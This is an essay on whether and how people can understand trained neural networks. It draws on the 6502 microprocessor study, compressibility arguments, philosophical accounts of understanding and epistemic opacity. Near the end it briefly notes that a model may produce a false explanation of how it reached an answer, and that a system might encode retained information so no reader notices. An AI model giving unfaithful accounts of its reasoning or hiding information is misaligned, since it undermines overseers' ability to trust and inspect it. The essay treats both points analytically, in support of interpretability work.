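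Turing-completeness provides almost no evidence about a particular trained network. The proofs rely on idealisations or external memory, and they concern what networks can express, not what training finds. A class can also be powerful without its members being hard to understand. Lookup tables of unlimited size can reproduce any function on inputs of limited length, but that is no reason to suspect that a particular table, such as a train timetable, contains a hidden program.

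Experiments give better evidence that the algorithmic level is open. Transformers with very similar designs learned modular addition by what appear to be different methods, and transformers that used shortcuts to track automata failed on inputs where a step-by-step method would have succeeded. These findings do not depend on any proof that a network is Turing-complete.

### The microprocessor study

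Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether complete data about a system is enough to understand it, so they chose a system that people already understood. The MOS 6502 is the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. An earlier team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out the wiring of its 3,510 transistors. A simulator based on that work could start three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and record the state of every transistor and wire. Jonas and Kording then analysed the recordings as neuroscientists analyse brains:

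| Method | Result | Why it doesn't explain the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Fix one transistor permanently on and see whether each game starts | 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and 186 stopped only one | There is no *Donkey Kong* transistor, only parts of adders and other general circuits |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness | The examples examined had no direct role in setting it |
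| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Summarise all the activity with six signals | Some signals followed the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | The match is real but reveals little about how the chip processes information |

Electrical engineering students learn a far better account. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as the unit that adds two numbers. That unit consists of one-bit adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors.

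The study counts against both inferences. The researchers had a complete record of every step, which any algorithm can provide, but it did not give them an explanation. The pessimistic inference fails too. With unlimited storage attached, the processor could run any program, so there would be no general method for predicting its behaviour, yet Jonas and Kording describe it as a system that people understand at all levels.

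The argument that we understand what we build applies to the 6502 processor, which people understand because engineers decided to put adders in it and knew where they were. The developers of a language model choose its architecture, data and training method, but nobody decides whether the model should have an equivalent of an adder, or where it should be.

This doesn't show that similar methods must fail on networks. The researchers had only three complicated behaviours to study, and they say they would have learned more from fixing single transistors if they could have made the chip repeat one operation. People who study networks can choose every input and alter any internal value. But full access doesn't settle what they should look for. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) considers an artificial network whose connections, dynamics, learning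 rule and entire training history are known, and concludes that it is still an open question what understanding such a network would mean.

### Compact descriptions

Lillicrap and Kording argue that meaningful understanding has so far always required a compact description. A network that learns to recognise objects takes fewer than 100 lines of code to define. After training it has millions of weights, and nobody can explain how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to those weights. Practitioners can use the code to build and improve other networks, which they can't do with the weights alone.

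Some tasks compress much better than others. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Go has perhaps 10^1600 plausible games (about 100 choices at each of 800 moves), so a rule that eliminates half of them leaves 5 × 10^1599. People have written books of advice on Go for centuries, and any short list of rules leaves out much of what those books contain about how to play better.

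Lillicrap and Kording expect broad, human-like abilities to be even harder to compress, because so much about the world is arbitrary. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. No short principle generates these facts, and people know about roughly 30,000 kinds of object.

This is a good argument that no short description can contain everything a language model has stored, but a less convincing one that we can't understand how the model uses it. A telephone directory is also incompressible, but anyone can understand how it works, because the rule for finding a name is separate from the entries. An induction head is a small example of the same separation, because it copies whatever followed the current word earlier in the text, regardless of what the words are. If most of a language model were organised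 this way, we could understand its methods without knowing every fact it contains. Whether it is, or whether its facts and methods are inseparable, is an empirical question.

Lillicrap and Kording also suggest that success would mean having an intermediate language in which people could write a good network without training it. In 2019 they knew of no such language. RASP now comes close for small tasks, because compilers can turn its programs into working transformers. People still have to train networks to recognise images or play Go.

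A short description of a network doesn't necessarily help people understand it. Researchers have compressed networks for a standard image-recognition test to about 100,000 weights, but Lillicrap and Kording stress that people can't read the results. The training script for the modular addition network is far shorter than the network's weights, and it determines them exactly if the arithmetic and random seed are fixed. The script is easy to follow, but it doesn't show that the network uses circles, and a person would have to carry out the entire training run to predict an answer from it.

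### Running the procedure on paper

A much stricter test would be whether a person can study a procedure for a while and then carry it out from memory on a blank sheet of paper, whereas the clerk may keep looking at the weights. Unlike the weights, the trigonometric description of the addition network passes this test, because a person with a table of cosines needs to remember only five frequencies and one formula.

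The result of the test depends more on a model's size than on its kind. A decision tree with a million branches fails as badly as a large network does. The test also has a loophole, because someone who memorised a training script, its seed and its data could in principle reconstruct the network on paper and then use it. To close it, we have to require that the person can reach a prediction without an enormous calculation.

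Philosophers of science have arrived at a similar requirement. Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* draws on several accounts of what it takes to understand why something happens. A person needs a roughly correct explanation without irrelevant information, and has to accept it, be justified in doing so, and be able to draw inferences from it. On one of these accounts, by Henk de Regt, the person should be able to see what follows from a theory without doing exact calculations. On another, by Alison Hills, the person should also be able to say what would happen in slightly different circumstances.

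Beisbart uses these conditions to ask whether networks help us understand things such as the weather, but we can also apply the conditions to the networks themselves. A clerk who has worked through a forward pass has a correct derivation of one output. The derivation includes billions of steps, most of which may not matter, and if one word of the prompt changes, the clerk has to recalculate almost everything that follows it. By contrast, Nanda and colleagues could predict from their account that removing a frequency would damage the network, and then check that it did.

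### Opacity and reliability

People disagree about whether we understand networks partly because they don't specify who "we" are and what we need to know. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) includes both in its definition of *epistemic opacity*. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. The addition network was opaque to its makers when they trained it and much less so after they had analysed it, although the algorithm stayed the same.

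Guest and colleagues could accept this definition and deny that the missing details are relevant. The details may be irrelevant to someone deciding whether a network might be conscious merely because it is complicated, but they are probably relevant to someone deciding whether to trust it on a new kind of input. Guest and colleagues do have a point that opacity is not unusual. Crooked Timber (2026) notes that people recognised it long ago in nature, in psychology and in society. For example, "sympathy" was once the name of a mechanism whose beginning and end people could observe but whose workings they could not.

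People can also have good reasons to rely on a process that is opaque to them. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, discuss the view that we may believe a model's results if the model is reliable, as shown by validation, tests of robustness, past successes and expert knowledge. But it is hard to know how far that reliability extends. In one of their examples, a network that replaced part of a climate model was highly accurate on its test data but failed once the sea surface was more than 4 kelvin warmer, because its training data included no such temperatures. The test scores did not reveal this limit, just as a perfect record up to 2099 does not show whether the weekday programs are right for later dates.

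### Where the formal results help

Jonas and Kording note that if they had known the processor contained adders, they could have searched for them. Theorems about architectures can help similarly by narrowing down what a network might contain and where it is likely to fail.

The formal facts can rule out some procedures. Suppose a log records 500 presses of a light switch, and a 32-layer transformer answers whether the light is on in a single pass, without writing out any intermediate steps. It can't have updated the state of the light once for each press, because 32 layers are too few for 500 successive updates. A researcher should therefore look for a shortcut, such as counting the presses all at once. If the model then generates an explanation that it followed the presses one by one, that explanation is false whatever its weights are.

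The formal facts also help predict failures on longer inputs. The light-switch problem is PARITY, which has no C-RASP program, so good results on logs of 50 presses are weak evidence about logs of 500. An engineer would do well to test much longer logs, as well as logs of the usual length with unusually many or few presses, where shortcuts tend to fail. Better still, the model could write down the state of the light after each press, or pass the log to an ordinary program. Most of the evidence for such predictions comes from small transformers trained on one task, so for a large language model they can suggest what to test but not what the result will be.

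Finally, the classification shows where a system can keep information. The weights of a fixed system don't change while it runs, so anything it retains from a conversation has to be in the window, in a summary or in external storage. If the context manager replaces the whole conversation with a summary of at most 1,000 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000, and the system keeps nothing else, it can retain at most 1,000 × log₂ 100,000 bits, or about 2 kilobytes. This limit holds even if the model encodes information in a way no reader would notice, but knowing the limit doesn't help anyone decode that information. If the system can also write files, the limit no longer applies, and someone who wants to know what the system has retained has to inspect the files as well.
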